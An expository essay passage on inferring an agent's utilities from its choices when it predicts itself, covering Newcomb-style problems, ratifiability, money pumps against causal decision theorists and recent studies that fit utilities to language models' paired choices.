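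An observer who treated this as a choice between two sums would conclude that the agent prefers $1,000,000 to $1,001,000. The observer needs to recover the agent's ranking of policies instead. If each policy has the same value whatever other policies are available, choices among policies satisfy WARP, but the acts that a policy produces may not. Suppose a predictor pays $100 to anyone who would choose tea from a menu of tea and coffee, but coffee from a menu of tea, coffee and water. An agent that cares far more about $100 than about drinks adopts that policy, and its choices of drink violate WARP.

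The observer also has to know which things the agent thinks depend on its decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares compare Newcomb's problem with one in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Cancer develops in 99 per cent of people with the lesion and 1 per cent of people without it. Smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent, and avoiding death from cancer is worth 1,000,000. In both problems, the agent's act is evidence about something worth far more than 1,000. But a functional decision theorist takes one box and smokes, because the prediction is based on a model of the agent's decision, while the lesion does not depend on that decision.

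| Problem | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box | both boxes | one box |
| Newcomb's problem, million visible | both boxes | both boxes | one box |
| Smoking and the lesion | refrains | smokes | smokes |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a copy | cooperates | defects | cooperates |

MacDermott and colleagues note that we can estimate the probabilities needed for an evidential agent by watching similar agents and recording their acts and outcomes. For a causal agent, we would have to assign acts at random in a way the predictor couldn't foresee. We couldn't tell from either kind of data whether a functional agent regards something as a predictor or as a lesion, since predictors and lesions can produce the same correlations.

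The same uncertainty arises when an agent has copies. MacDermott and colleagues point out that changing an agent's policy could mean changing how its source code compiles on one machine or everywhere the code runs. An agent that thinks it shares its policy with its copy expects $1,000,000 if it cooperates and $1,000 if it defects, so it cooperates for the money. An observer who thought the agent regarded the copy's choice as independent would need another explanation for its cooperation, perhaps that it cared about the copy.

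Yudkowsky and Soares defend their theory by imagining that someone offers a causal decision theorist two binding commitments. Before the prediction, the causal decision theorist would bind itself to take one box, because this would affect what the predictor does. It would refuse to bind itself not to smoke, because this would have no effect on cancer. They conclude that this difference between the two problems should matter to a rational agent. Causal decision theorists reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to what an agent will do, not to how it decides, so any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box.

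### Comparing acts in pairs

Other philosophers want to keep the causal answer to Newcomb's problem without relying on act credences. Several of their rules agree when there are only two acts. Define the *margin* of A over B as

M(A, B) = [U(A|A) − U(B|A)] − [U(B|B) − U(A|B)].

The first bracket is how much better the agent would think A is than B if it learned that it would do A. The second is how much better it would think B is than A if it learned that it would do B. The agent prefers A if the margin is positive. David James Barnett calls this *graded ratifiability*, because an act that falls slightly short of being ratifiable can beat one that falls far short.

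In Death in Damascus, with the usual payoffs, going to Aleppo fails by 0.7 and staying in Damascus fails by 1.7. Aleppo therefore has a margin of 1 over Damascus, and the man goes to Aleppo however likely he thinks he is to choose either act. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes has a margin of 2,000 over taking one.

If survival is worth a in Aleppo and d in Damascus, the margin is a − d, and the difference in V between the two cities is 0.1(a − d). Under either rule, the man goes to Aleppo exactly when a is greater than d, so an observer can't tell from this choice which rule he uses. Suppose he is also offered a bonus for staying in Damascus, whether or not he survives. Under the margin rule, he is indifferent when the bonus is worth half of a − d, because the bonus counts in both brackets. Under evidential decision theory, he is indifferent when it is worth a tenth of a − d. An observer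 who inferred a − d from the bonus using the wrong rule would be off by a factor of five.

An observer also can't tell from the margins how much the agent cares about things it can't change. In one of Podgorski's examples, a perfect predictor has filled one of two boxes. If it foresaw that the agent would choose box A, it put $10,000 there. If it foresaw box B, it put $1,000 there and also paid $1,000,000 into the agent's bank account yesterday. An evidential decision theorist chooses B. An agent following the margin rule chooses A, because A improves on its alternative by $10,000 and B by only $1,000. If the predictor foresaw B, the million is in the bank whichever box the agent takes, so it cancels out. In general, adding the same amount to every payoff that follows a given prediction leaves the margins unchanged. An observer can rule out such additions only if the same outcome appears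 under different predictions and the agent values it equally each time.

Spencer (2023), in *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, objects that graded ratifiability conflicts with the platitude that an agent may always knowingly choose its best option. In the bank account case, for example, an agent that settles on box B knows that B holds $1,000 and A holds nothing, but the margin rule forbids it to take B. Gallow rejects the platitude in *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*. Podgorski mentions a less drastic solution, which permits both acts when both are ratifiable and compares margins only when neither is. This would remove the conflict in this case, but the agent's choices would then reveal less about its payoffs.

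### When the pairs form a cycle

With more than two acts, the margins can form a cycle. In the example with X, Y and Z, X beats Y by 1, Y beats Z by 1, and Z beats X by 2. Any rule that follows the margins in pairs therefore violates WARP. According to Gallow, Barnett accepts the cyclic preferences. Other rules give the agent something to choose from the full menu:

| Rule | Choice from X, Y and Z |
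|---|---|
| Evidential decision theory | X |
| Benchmark theory | Y |
| Tournament theory | any of the three |
| Gallow's rule | Y or Z |

*Benchmark theory* comes from Wedgwood (2013), in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*. An agent's task, in his view, is to do as well as it can in the state it is actually in, so it shouldn't care whether that state is a pleasant one. It should compare each act only with the alternatives in the same state. The simplest version of the theory scores an act by

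sum over states K of P(K given A) × [u(outcome of A in K) − b(K)],

where the benchmark b(K) is the average payoff in K of all the acts on the menu. For X, Y and Z the scores are 2/3, 4/3 and 2/3. The agent's choices from this menu and its pairs are the same as those of an agent that takes the ratifiable act with the highest V, so an observer couldn't distinguish the two rules here.

Wedgwood designed the theory for cases like Mary's. In one, you can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but you are sure only a psychopath would press it. Pressing is worth 10 if you aren't a psychopath and −100 if you are, and not pressing is worth 0. Pressing falls 50 short of its benchmark and not pressing falls 5 short, so you shouldn't press.

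Wedgwood admits that adding a large number of insane options can reverse the choice. In his example, a predictor put $100 in the left box and $120 in the right if it foresaw "Left", and $1,000 in the left box and $500 in the right if it foresaw "Right". With only these two options, Left scores −10 and Right scores −250, so the agent chooses Left. Adding just two options that pay nothing reverses this. They lower the benchmarks from $110 to $55 and from $750 to $375, so Left scores 45 and Right scores 125. This violates WARP. It also violates Expansion, since the agent would choose Left from a menu of Left and the two worthless options.

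Podgorski reports that Wedgwood's remedy is to exclude options that don't deserve to be taken seriously, such as dominated ones, before setting the benchmark. He objects that a good rule shouldn't need this protection, and uses a point of R. A. Briggs's to show that it isn't enough. In his version of Death in Damascus, a third city, Babylon, is worth −1 whatever Death predicted. The other cities are never worse than Babylon and usually far better, but they are also worth −1 if Death predicted Babylon. Aleppo falls about 266 short of its benchmark and Damascus about 366, while Babylon exactly meets its own, so the agent has to go to Babylon. Excluding Babylon as dominated solves the problem. But if Babylon is even slightly better when Death predicts it, it is no longer dominated, and the agent has to go there after all. This is a serious defect in the remedy, because the agent's choice depends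 entirely on a difference it hardly cares about.

Podgorski's *tournament theory* uses the margins only to determine which act wins each pair. The agent may choose any act in the *top cycle*, the smallest set of acts that each beat everything outside the set. X, Y and Z beat each other in a circle, so all three are permissible. Y is permissible on the full menu but not when only X and Y are available, so alpha fails.

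Expansion holds if the margins stay the same on every menu. An act is in the top cycle exactly when a chain leads from it to every other act on the menu, with no act in the chain losing to the next. If an act has such chains on each of two menus, it also has them on their union.

Under tournament theory, unlike benchmark theory, adding an option the agent wouldn't choose never changes which other options are permissible. An observer can test for this, but won't learn any more about utilities from larger menus than from pairs, because the results for pairs determine which options are permissible in larger menus.

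The price is that an agent may sometimes choose a dominated act. Podgorski discusses a case from Hare and Hedden with three crates and a perfect predictor:

| Act the predictor foresaw | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,001 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B beats A by 1, C beats B by 1, and A beats C by 1,000. All three are permissible, although A never yields more than B and sometimes yields less. Podgorski replies that the case is puzzling. For each crate, there is a good argument for preferring another, so no choice is clearly better than the rest. He also notes that on every theory, adding a better option can make a permissible one impermissible. On his theory, adding an option can also make an impermissible one permissible.

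Gallow thinks cyclic preferences are irrational, and his rule breaks cycles at their weakest point. The agent lists its pairwise preferences from the largest margin to the smallest and works down the list, striking out any preference that would complete a cycle with those it has kept. (If margins tie, an act is permissible if it comes out on top under some suitable way of breaking the ties.) In his main example, a predictor is right 80 per cent of the time and otherwise equally likely to name either of the other two boxes:

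| Box the predictor foresaw | Where it put the money |
|---|---|
| P | $50 in R |
| Q | $150 in P |
| R | $100 in Q |

If the agent learned that it would take P, it would value P at $15 and Q at $10. If it learned that it would take Q, it would value P at $120 and Q at $10. P therefore beats Q by $5 + $110 = $115. Similarly, Q beats R by $80, and R beats P by $15, the smallest of the three margins. The agent drops its preference for R over P and ranks P first, then Q, then R.

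This ranking is transitive, but it holds only for the full menu. The agent takes R when only P and R are available, so its choices violate alpha and WARP. Expansion can fail too. Suppose W beats B by 3, B beats A by 2, and A beats W by 1. The agent then takes W from these three. Suppose also that W beats C, A beats C by 10, and C beats B by 9. The agent takes W from W and C, but it takes A from all four, because it now strikes out its preference for B over A.

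In return, large menus provide information that Podgorski's agent never reveals. If Gallow's agent chooses in a circle from the pairs and then takes P from the full menu, an observer can infer that R's margin over P is no larger than either of the other two margins. Gallow's rule also solves the problem with the roads. Damascus beats every road to Aleppo by 6, so the agent goes to Damascus however many roads there are.

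Gallow's rule can lead an agent to prefer a dominated act. In an example he takes from Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, a predictor puts $100 in whichever of two boxes, one black and one white, it thinks the agent won't point to. The predictor is always right if the agent points with its left hand, but right only half the time if the agent points with its right. Using the right hand also costs a small fee, so whichever box holds the money, pointing to a box with the right hand pays slightly less than pointing to the same box with the left. But an agent that uses its left hand gets nothing, while one that uses its right gets about $50 on average. Under Gallow's rule, pointing to the black box with the right hand beats pointing to the white box with the left by $100 minus twice the fee, and loses to pointing to the black box with the left by only twice the fee. The same is true with the colours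 swapped, so the agent uses its right hand.

Gallow defends this by imagining that God lets you name any number and gives you that many days in heaven. Every number is worse than some larger one, but you have to name one, so being worse than an alternative can't rule out a choice. With the boxes, too, the agent has a reason to prefer another option to whichever one it considers. As he puts it, "Everyone's sin is no one's sin." An observer who relied on dominance and saw the agent pay the fee might conclude that it liked using its right hand, when it only wanted the $100.

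## Does the threat of exploitation force the axioms on such an agent?

An observer could assume the axioms instead of testing them. The usual argument for this is that an agent that violates the standard axioms will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off for certain, so a capable agent will learn to satisfy them. In the classic example, the *money pump*, someone prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok, and Amsterdam to Cardiff. Starting with a ticket to Amsterdam, she pays $1 to swap it for Bangkok, $1 to swap that for Cardiff, and $1 to swap back to Amsterdam. She ends up with her original ticket and $3 less. A *Dutch book* is a similar set of bets, each of which the agent accepts although together they guarantee a loss.

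The argument assumes that preferences stay fixed during the trades. If the traveller had heard about a storm in Bangkok after the first trade, she might also have paid to return to Amsterdam, even though her preferences could have been transitive at every moment. For an agent that predicts itself, its own decision is news that can change its preferences in the same way. *Death in Damascus*, a web article named after the puzzle, gives an example in which the man is offered a $1 ticket before he chooses a city. The ticket pays $11 if he survives. If he thinks he has an even chance, the ticket is worth $5.50 to him and he buys it. Once he has chosen, he is almost sure that Death will be waiting for him, so he sells the ticket back for a cent. He has lost 99 cents without ever having cyclic preferences.

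### An offer that loses money on average

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) turns this into a general scheme. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both think her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

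| The seller predicted | Box 1 holds | Box 2 holds |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | nothing | $3 |
| Box 2 | $3 | nothing |
| Neither | $3 | $3 |

Whichever box he buys contains money only if the seller was wrong, so he loses $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25). An evidential decision theorist therefore buys neither.

A causal decision theorist always wants to buy a box. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his probabilities that the seller predicted box 1, box 2 and neither. Box 1 holds money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Buying that box has a causal expected utility of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

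His act credences affect which box looks better, but at least one always looks worth buying. If he is sure he will buy box 1, he expects that buying box 2 would gain him at least 0.75 × $3 − $1 = $1.25. If he is sure he will buy neither, and the seller's mistakes are equally likely to name either box, he expects that buying either one would gain him about $1.63.

This buyer doesn't violate the axioms when he buys. He ranks the three acts by expected utility, using one set of probabilities, as Savage requires. He also can't blame the predictor for giving him poor options, the usual excuse in Newcomb's problem, because he could have walked away without losing anything. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, a causal decision theorist who expects an empty box would never pay more than $1,000 to play.

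### A guaranteed loss

Oesterheld and Conitzer make the loss certain by adding a choice before the sale. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. Letting the buyer undo his purchase afterward for a small fee might not work, because a buyer who foresees that he will undo it may not buy in the first place.

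The buyer knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average by doing so. He therefore pays the $0.20. This guarantees that he loses money, although he would have lost nothing if he had refused both offers.

Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this with other cases where a causal decision theorist changes his mind. In Newcomb's problem, he would bind himself to taking one box before the prediction, while he can still influence it, but not afterwards. He loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday. He changes his mind because he is predicting his purchase on Monday and deciding on it on Tuesday.

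*Frustration and Delay* describes a related case with two boxes, one of which contains $1,000,000. The agent can choose a box now, or take a free $1,000 and choose in five minutes. A brain scan has already detected which box it will eventually choose. An agent that follows causal decision theory declines the $1,000 and foreseeably ends up $1,000 poorer.

### Is the predictor to blame?

The seller only has to predict a causal decision theorist slightly better than chance, which weakens the objection that nobody could predict him well enough to make these offers. If she were right 55 per cent of the time about which box he buys, she could put $2.10 in the box she expects him not to buy. At least one box would still look worth $1.05 to him, but the box he bought would contain only 0.45 × $2.10, or about 95 cents, on average. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention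 an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61 per cent more often than it had lost over about 2.2 million rounds. A seller who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends causal decision theory but agrees that a predictor can be moderately accurate by using ordinary statistical patterns. He argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the person's thoughts. The person could not then tell whether they were the simulation, so causal decision theory would recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* calculates that if the agent thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated, taking one box is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

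The same thought doesn't stop a deterministic agent from buying one of the seller's boxes. Suppose it expects to decline. If it is the simulation, the real agent will decline too, so its choice as the simulation doesn't affect the money. If it is real, both boxes contain $3, so buying still looks better.

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz objects that the buyer shouldn't act on the beliefs he had before deliberating. Schwarz holds that an agent's choice must have the highest expected utility at the time of choice. None of the three acts passes that test, as in the earlier example where the predictor simulates the agent, so the buyer should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, the buyer buys a full box at least half the time and gains at least 50 cents on average, so he has no reason to pay on Monday. He also does better than the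 evidential decision theorist, who gets nothing.

If the seller can foresee how the agent's indecision will end, the problem has no equilibrium, and Schwarz suggests that rationality may neither permit nor forbid any of the options. A seller who knows a program's code can foresee this, so Schwarz's reply offers the least guidance in the case where AI systems are most vulnerable to exploitation.

An unpredictable coin doesn't always help either. If the seller can see the buyer toss it, she can threaten to empty both boxes whenever he does. A causal decision theorist then never tosses the coin and buys a box as before.

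Oesterheld and Conitzer consider two changes to causal decision theory. In the first, the buyer chooses one policy for both days and sticks to it. He would then refuse to pay on Monday, because buying nothing is a better policy than paying, but he would still buy a box if the seller made only the Tuesday offer. In the second, he considers several sets of probabilities and judges each act by its lowest expected value under any of them. If box 1 has only a 0.25 chance of holding money under one set, and box 2 has only a 0.25 chance under another, he values each box at −$0.25 and buys neither. The second change avoids the loss by giving up the single set of probabilities that Savage's axioms imply.

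### Refusing to pay for a coin

Arif Ahmed raised another objection in 2014, and Lu sets it out in detail in *On Dicing with Death*. Death predicts where the man will go, but cannot predict the toss of a certain coin. For a small fee, the man can toss this coin to choose his city. Suppose Death predicts the man's own choices almost perfectly, and survival is worth 10 in either city. Tossing the coin then raises the man's chance of survival from almost zero to one half.

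But tossing never has the highest causal expected utility. Whatever the man believes about where Death is, the values of the two cities add up to 10, so at least one city is worth 5 or more, while the coin is worth 5 minus the fee. Tossing is still worse in deliberational equilibrium, where he is equally inclined towards each city and values both at 5. An observer who thought of the coin as a way to avoid death could wrongly conclude that the man valued a half chance of survival at less than the fee.

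*Dicing with death*, a blog post defending causal decision theory, replies that an undecided man is already a kind of chance device. Whether he needs the coin depends on what Death can foresee:

| Death can foresee | Average for the undecided man | Average for an evidential decision theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how the man's indecision ends | 5 | 5 minus the fee |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
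| Only how the man's indecision ends | 0 | 5 minus the fee |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The objection depends on the third row, but being undecided is no longer an equilibrium there. A man who knows that Death can foresee how his indecision will end expects to die if he stays undecided, so going straight to either city looks better. Paying for the coin isn't stable either, because a man who is certain he will toss it would rather skip the toss and save the fee. To make this more vivid, the post supposes that the fee is both his arms. It concludes that no choice is stable, but tossing the coin is the best of the unstable ones.

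Lu argues that the story is incomplete until we explain why Death can predict the man so well but not the coin, and that tossing the coin may seem less obviously right once we have an explanation. Such a difference is easy to explain for a computer program, because someone with a copy of the program could predict how it breaks ties but not the output of a physical random-number generator attached to the original.

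### Pumping the cycle

The agent in the earlier example takes the ratifiable act with the highest evidential value, so it chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. It seems easy to exploit with a money pump.

Suppose it holds X, and we offer to swap X for Z, then Z for Y, then Y for X, at 0.1 per swap. The predictor foresees which act it will hold at the end. If the agent treats each pair as the whole menu, it makes all three swaps and ends up with X again, 0.3 poorer. But an agent that foresees the later offers can work backwards:

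1. If it held Y, it would pay for X.
2. If it held Z, it would know that buying Y leads to X. It prefers Z to X, so it would keep Z.
3. Since it would keep Z, its first choice is between X and Z, and it pays 0.1 for Z.

It makes one swap and stops. The fee isn't wasted, because the predictor foresaw Z, so X would have paid nothing.

A different sequence does exploit this foresight. The agent can either be offered X first, with a choice between Y and Z if it refuses, or pay 0.1 to be offered Z first, with a choice between X and Y if it refuses. It knows that if it doesn't pay, refusing X would lead to Y, so it would take X. If it pays, refusing Z would lead to X, so it would take Z. It is therefore choosing between X for free and Z for 0.1, and it pays. But it could have had Z for free by refusing X and then choosing Z, which would have left it 0.1 better off whatever the predictor foresaw.

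The idea comes from Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* (2022), which uses higher stakes. Three boxes, A, B and C, are arranged in a circle. The predictor puts $100 in the box after the one it expects the agent to end up with, and a bill for $100 in the box after that. It is right 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise equally likely to predict either of the other two boxes. Whatever box the agent picks first, someone offers to swap it for the next one for $60. Suppose the agent picks A. If it expects to keep A, it values A at 0 and B at 0.8 × $100 − 0.1 × $100 = $70. If it expects to swap, it values A at −$70 and B at 0. Either way it values B $70 more than A, so it pays $60 for a box it could have picked first for free, even if it knew from the start that the offer was coming.

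Gallow compares this to a tragedy of the commons, in which people who each act sensibly ruin something they share, because an agent that can't bind its future self is like a series of separate agents who can't coordinate. Schwarz replies that such tragedies need conflicting interests, and this agent wants the same total at every stage. He thinks the case is more like Newcomb's problem, because the predictor puts a bill in the first box if the agent will swap and nothing if it won't. This explains why the two agents are offered boxes with different contents, but it doesn't justify paying $60 for a box the agent could have had for free under any prediction.

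Even so, the agent doesn't need a fixed ranking to avoid the fee. If it could settle its whole plan at the start when facing X, Y and Z, it would choose Y and pay nothing, although its choices from pairs would still form a cycle. Gallow also argues that adding C changes the choice between A and B, because C creates a chain of preferences leading back from B to A. He thinks a consistency condition properly applies only when a new option creates no such cycle. An observer who accepts this can't use the condition to rule out cyclic choices.

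### How much an observer can assume

Exploitation is a serious threat to AI systems that people can copy or inspect. As Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, anyone who can predict a causal decision theorist has an incentive to make it these offers. But a system learns only from losses it suffers or foresees, and most training tasks contain no seller who makes such offers.

The threat of such losses also doesn't give every agent a reason to adopt the same rule. *Dutch-Booking CDT*, a post its author has since replaced with a better version of the argument, claims that a causal decision theorist can be Dutch-booked if its causal expectations differ from its evidential ones. That would be a reason to rank acts by V, but it wouldn't show that agents must satisfy Savage's axioms with fixed probabilities for the states. *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* uses risk aversion to respond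 to similar cases, but accepts that it can't be the whole answer.

An evidential decision theorist, a buyer who judges each box by its worst probabilities and a sufficiently risk-averse buyer would all refuse both boxes. Suppose an observer sees this refusal and assumes that the buyer satisfies Savage's axioms, with the seller's predictions as the states. At least one box must have a probability of 1/2 or more of holding money, so the observer has to conclude that losing $1 matters to the buyer at least as much as gaining $2. But the first two buyers may value every dollar equally.

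The threat of exploitation therefore gives an observer some reason to expect that a capable system will avoid plans that are certain to waste money, at least in trades it is likely to face. It doesn't justify assuming that the system has a fixed ranking of acts. An observer who fits utilities on that assumption can mistake caution about predictors for a hatred of losing money.

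## What has been inferred from the choices of AI systems?

Some researchers have tested whether language models have a stable ranking before inferring utilities from their answers. In the best-known study, *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes. They found that larger models answered more consistently, and concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow. Later studies have found more inconsistency. None of these studies measured or varied what a model expected to choose while estimating its utilities, so they don't show whether a model's ranking would change with that expectation.

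### Fitting utilities to paired choices

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only the answer "A" or "B". They usually asked about each pair ten times in each order. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some, concentrating on pairs whose outcomes had similar estimated utilities and had appeared in few comparisons.

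They then fitted a *random utility model*, in which the utility of an outcome varies from one answer to the next. Each outcome has a mean utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model chooses x with probability Φ(1), or about 0.84.

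This method gives utilities a scale without using lotteries, because it treats a more reliable choice as a sign of a larger difference in utility. But that scale needn't match von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Someone might choose $101 over $100 every time and still think the difference trivial. Mazeika and colleagues checked this by adding lotteries to the list, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and comparing the fitted utility of each lottery with the average utility of its prizes. The two were closer in more capable models, including when the models had to judge the probabilities themselves, as with the result of an election.

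Larger models also had firmer preferences, which the researchers took as a sign of completeness. In randomly chosen sets of three outcomes, the probability of a preference cycle fell below 1 per cent for the largest models.

"Fit" here means accuracy on comparisons the researchers left out of the fitting, counting only which outcome the model chose more often. A good fit therefore means that one ordering predicts most of the majority answers. It doesn't establish that the numbers are outcome utilities in Savage's sense. The prompt describes the options as observations about the world, and its question is about the state they imply. This is closer to Jeffrey's question of how welcome a piece of news would be. A model might prefer an outcome for what it is a sign of or would lead to. In a separate test, Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models valued some states for what they would probably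 lead to.

The most widely alarming results were exchange rates. For each good X, the researchers fitted a curve

U(N units of X) = a × ln(N) + b,

and calculated how many units of one good were worth a given amount of another. They estimated that GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The logarithm makes such ratios sensitive to small differences. Suppose both curves have a slope of 0.2. A rate of ten to one then corresponds to a utility gap of 0.2 × ln(10), or 0.46. If the two variances add up to 1, a model with that gap chooses the favoured option only 68 per cent of the time. The bias may be real, but a tenfold exchange rate can come from a fairly mild preference.

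### Order, wording and noise

When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome was listed first, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow a tie. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into an even split, and the fitted utilities then predict other choices better.

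*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) partly supports this interpretation. It offered models pairs of gambles and then swapped their positions. When the two gambles had equal estimated utility, the models chose the same position both times in 42 per cent of cases. When one gamble offered a higher return at a higher risk, they did so in 14 per cent. Position therefore matters most when the options are about equally good. But an observer needs choices that trade risk against return to estimate a model's attitude to risk, so even 14 per cent could distort the estimate.

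Mazeika and colleagues also varied the language, spelling, phrasing and option labels, and put long passages of software code before the question. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, each model's utilities stayed highly correlated across these variations. Even when the correlation across hundreds of outcomes is high, outcomes with similar utilities can switch order.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked whether noise around a single ranking could explain the remaining inconsistencies. Seven models with publicly available weights compared every pair within each of four 50-item lists: jokes, people in the path of a runaway car, US cities by population and isotopes by half-life. If one ranking lies behind the answers and the noise is the same for every item, then whenever x usually beats y and y usually beats z, x must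 beat z at least as often as x beats y or y beats z, whichever is more frequent. In nearly every case, the models violated this condition by more than noise could explain, even when the researchers compared only answers to the same wording with the items in the same order.

This test doesn't quite refute Mazeika's model, which gives each outcome its own variance. If x, y and z have means of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 0.1, 0.1 and 10, then x beats y 99 per cent of the time and y beats z 62 per cent, but x beats z only 74 per cent. The condition fails even though there is a single ranking. But Chawla and colleagues also found cycles of majorities, which no choice of variances can produce. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

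Their explanation is that each model has several rankings and uses one of them for each answer. Three rankings are enough for a cycle. If a model is equally likely to use the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY, it chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X two thirds of the time each. In their model, the probability of choosing i over j is

P(i over j) = sum over rankings k of πₖ × [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) × S(θₖ(i) − θₖ(j))].

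Here πₖ is the probability of using ranking k, αₖ is the probability of then choosing at random, θₖ gives each item's score in that ranking, and S(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) turns a difference in scores into a probability. On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings was 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, 2.6 for human respondents and 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that these rankings reflect different systems of value, which a model could have absorbed from the many people who wrote its training text. But another model, OLMo 3 7B, also needed about 4.9 rankings to compare the populations of US cities, which is a question of fact, not values. Some of the extra rankings must therefore reflect confused knowledge or rules of thumb. In tests on artificial data, the method was also less reliable with five rankings than with four or fewer.

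A self-predicting agent could produce a similar record with only one set of outcome utilities. An agent facing the Nice Demon settles on different acts depending on its starting point, so its pooled choices would look like a mixture of rankings. This probably doesn't explain the answers about jokes and cities, because nothing in those tasks depended on a prediction of the answer.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values*, used a different test, based on the principle that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika's list and used another language model to write three worse and three better versions of each. They asked the model being tested to choose between each of the seven versions, including the original, and each of 30 fixed statements, repeating each question 20 times. A series of seven counts as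 coherent only if the model never chooses a better version less often than a worse one against the same statement.

| Model | Coherent series, reasoning off | Coherent series, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Coherence didn't increase steadily with model size, contrary to the trend in the earlier study. The test is strict, since a single different answer out of 20 can make a whole series fail. Ajayi and colleagues also relied on a language model to check that each version was better than the last. But the test's strictness doesn't explain why the same models did much better when they reasoned first. An observer who fits utilities to quick answers may be describing preferences that the model would revise after some thought. While reasoning, a model could also consider what it is likely to choose, but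 the experiment didn't look for that.

### Do the fitted utilities guide behaviour?

Mazeika and colleagues describe their method as mainly stated preference, since they asked models what they preferred instead of watching them act. They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities apply beyond paired choices, but these answers are still stated preferences.

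*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. It first fits utilities by Mazeika's method, and these predict more than 85 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. It then tells a model that its work is entered in a competition and that a sponsor will fund a particular outcome if it wins. Each comparison uses two prompts that differ only in whether that outcome comes from the top or bottom third of the model's ranking. A judge compares the two resulting pieces of work twice, once in each order. Across 8,400 such pairs of prompts, the study finds that the models' preferences fail to work as incentives.

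This doesn't prove that the fitted utilities are wrong. A model that already does its best, or doubts that the sponsor will pay, has no reason to write better for a better prize. But an observer can't assume that a system's answers to "A or B" questions are enough to predict what it will do.

### Checking and training models against theorems

Most of these studies test a few signs of coherence. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using representation theorems instead, because they specify exactly which choices are compatible with a given kind of rationality. Researchers can invent choice problems, give them to a model and check whether its answers are compatible with that kind of rationality, without knowing the right answers. If the model passes, no further test of the same data could show a violation. If it fails, the size of the failure can be used as a penalty in training.

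Andrews's first test applies a theorem of Bruno de Finetti's to a model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 each. Someone could sell it two bets for 30 cents each, one paying 50 cents if it rains and the other paying 50 cents if it doesn't. The model pays 60 cents and gets back 50 whatever the weather. The penalty is this certain loss per dollar of total stakes, which here is 0.1. The penalty is provably zero exactly when the model's probabilities are consistent with one another.

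His second test, from the economist Sydney Afriat, applies to purchases. Suppose an agent has $10 to spend on two goods. At prices of $1 and $2, it buys 2 units of the first and 4 of the second. At prices of $2 and $1, it buys 4 of the first and 2 of the second. Each time, it could have bought the other bundle for $8, so it seems to prefer each bundle to the other. A common measure of this inconsistency is how much the budgets must shrink to remove it, which here is 20 per cent. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues (2023) applied this measure to GPT-3.5, whose choices needed an average reduction of less than 0.3 per cent. He notes that their problems had only two goods and few budgets, so harder tests might find more violations.

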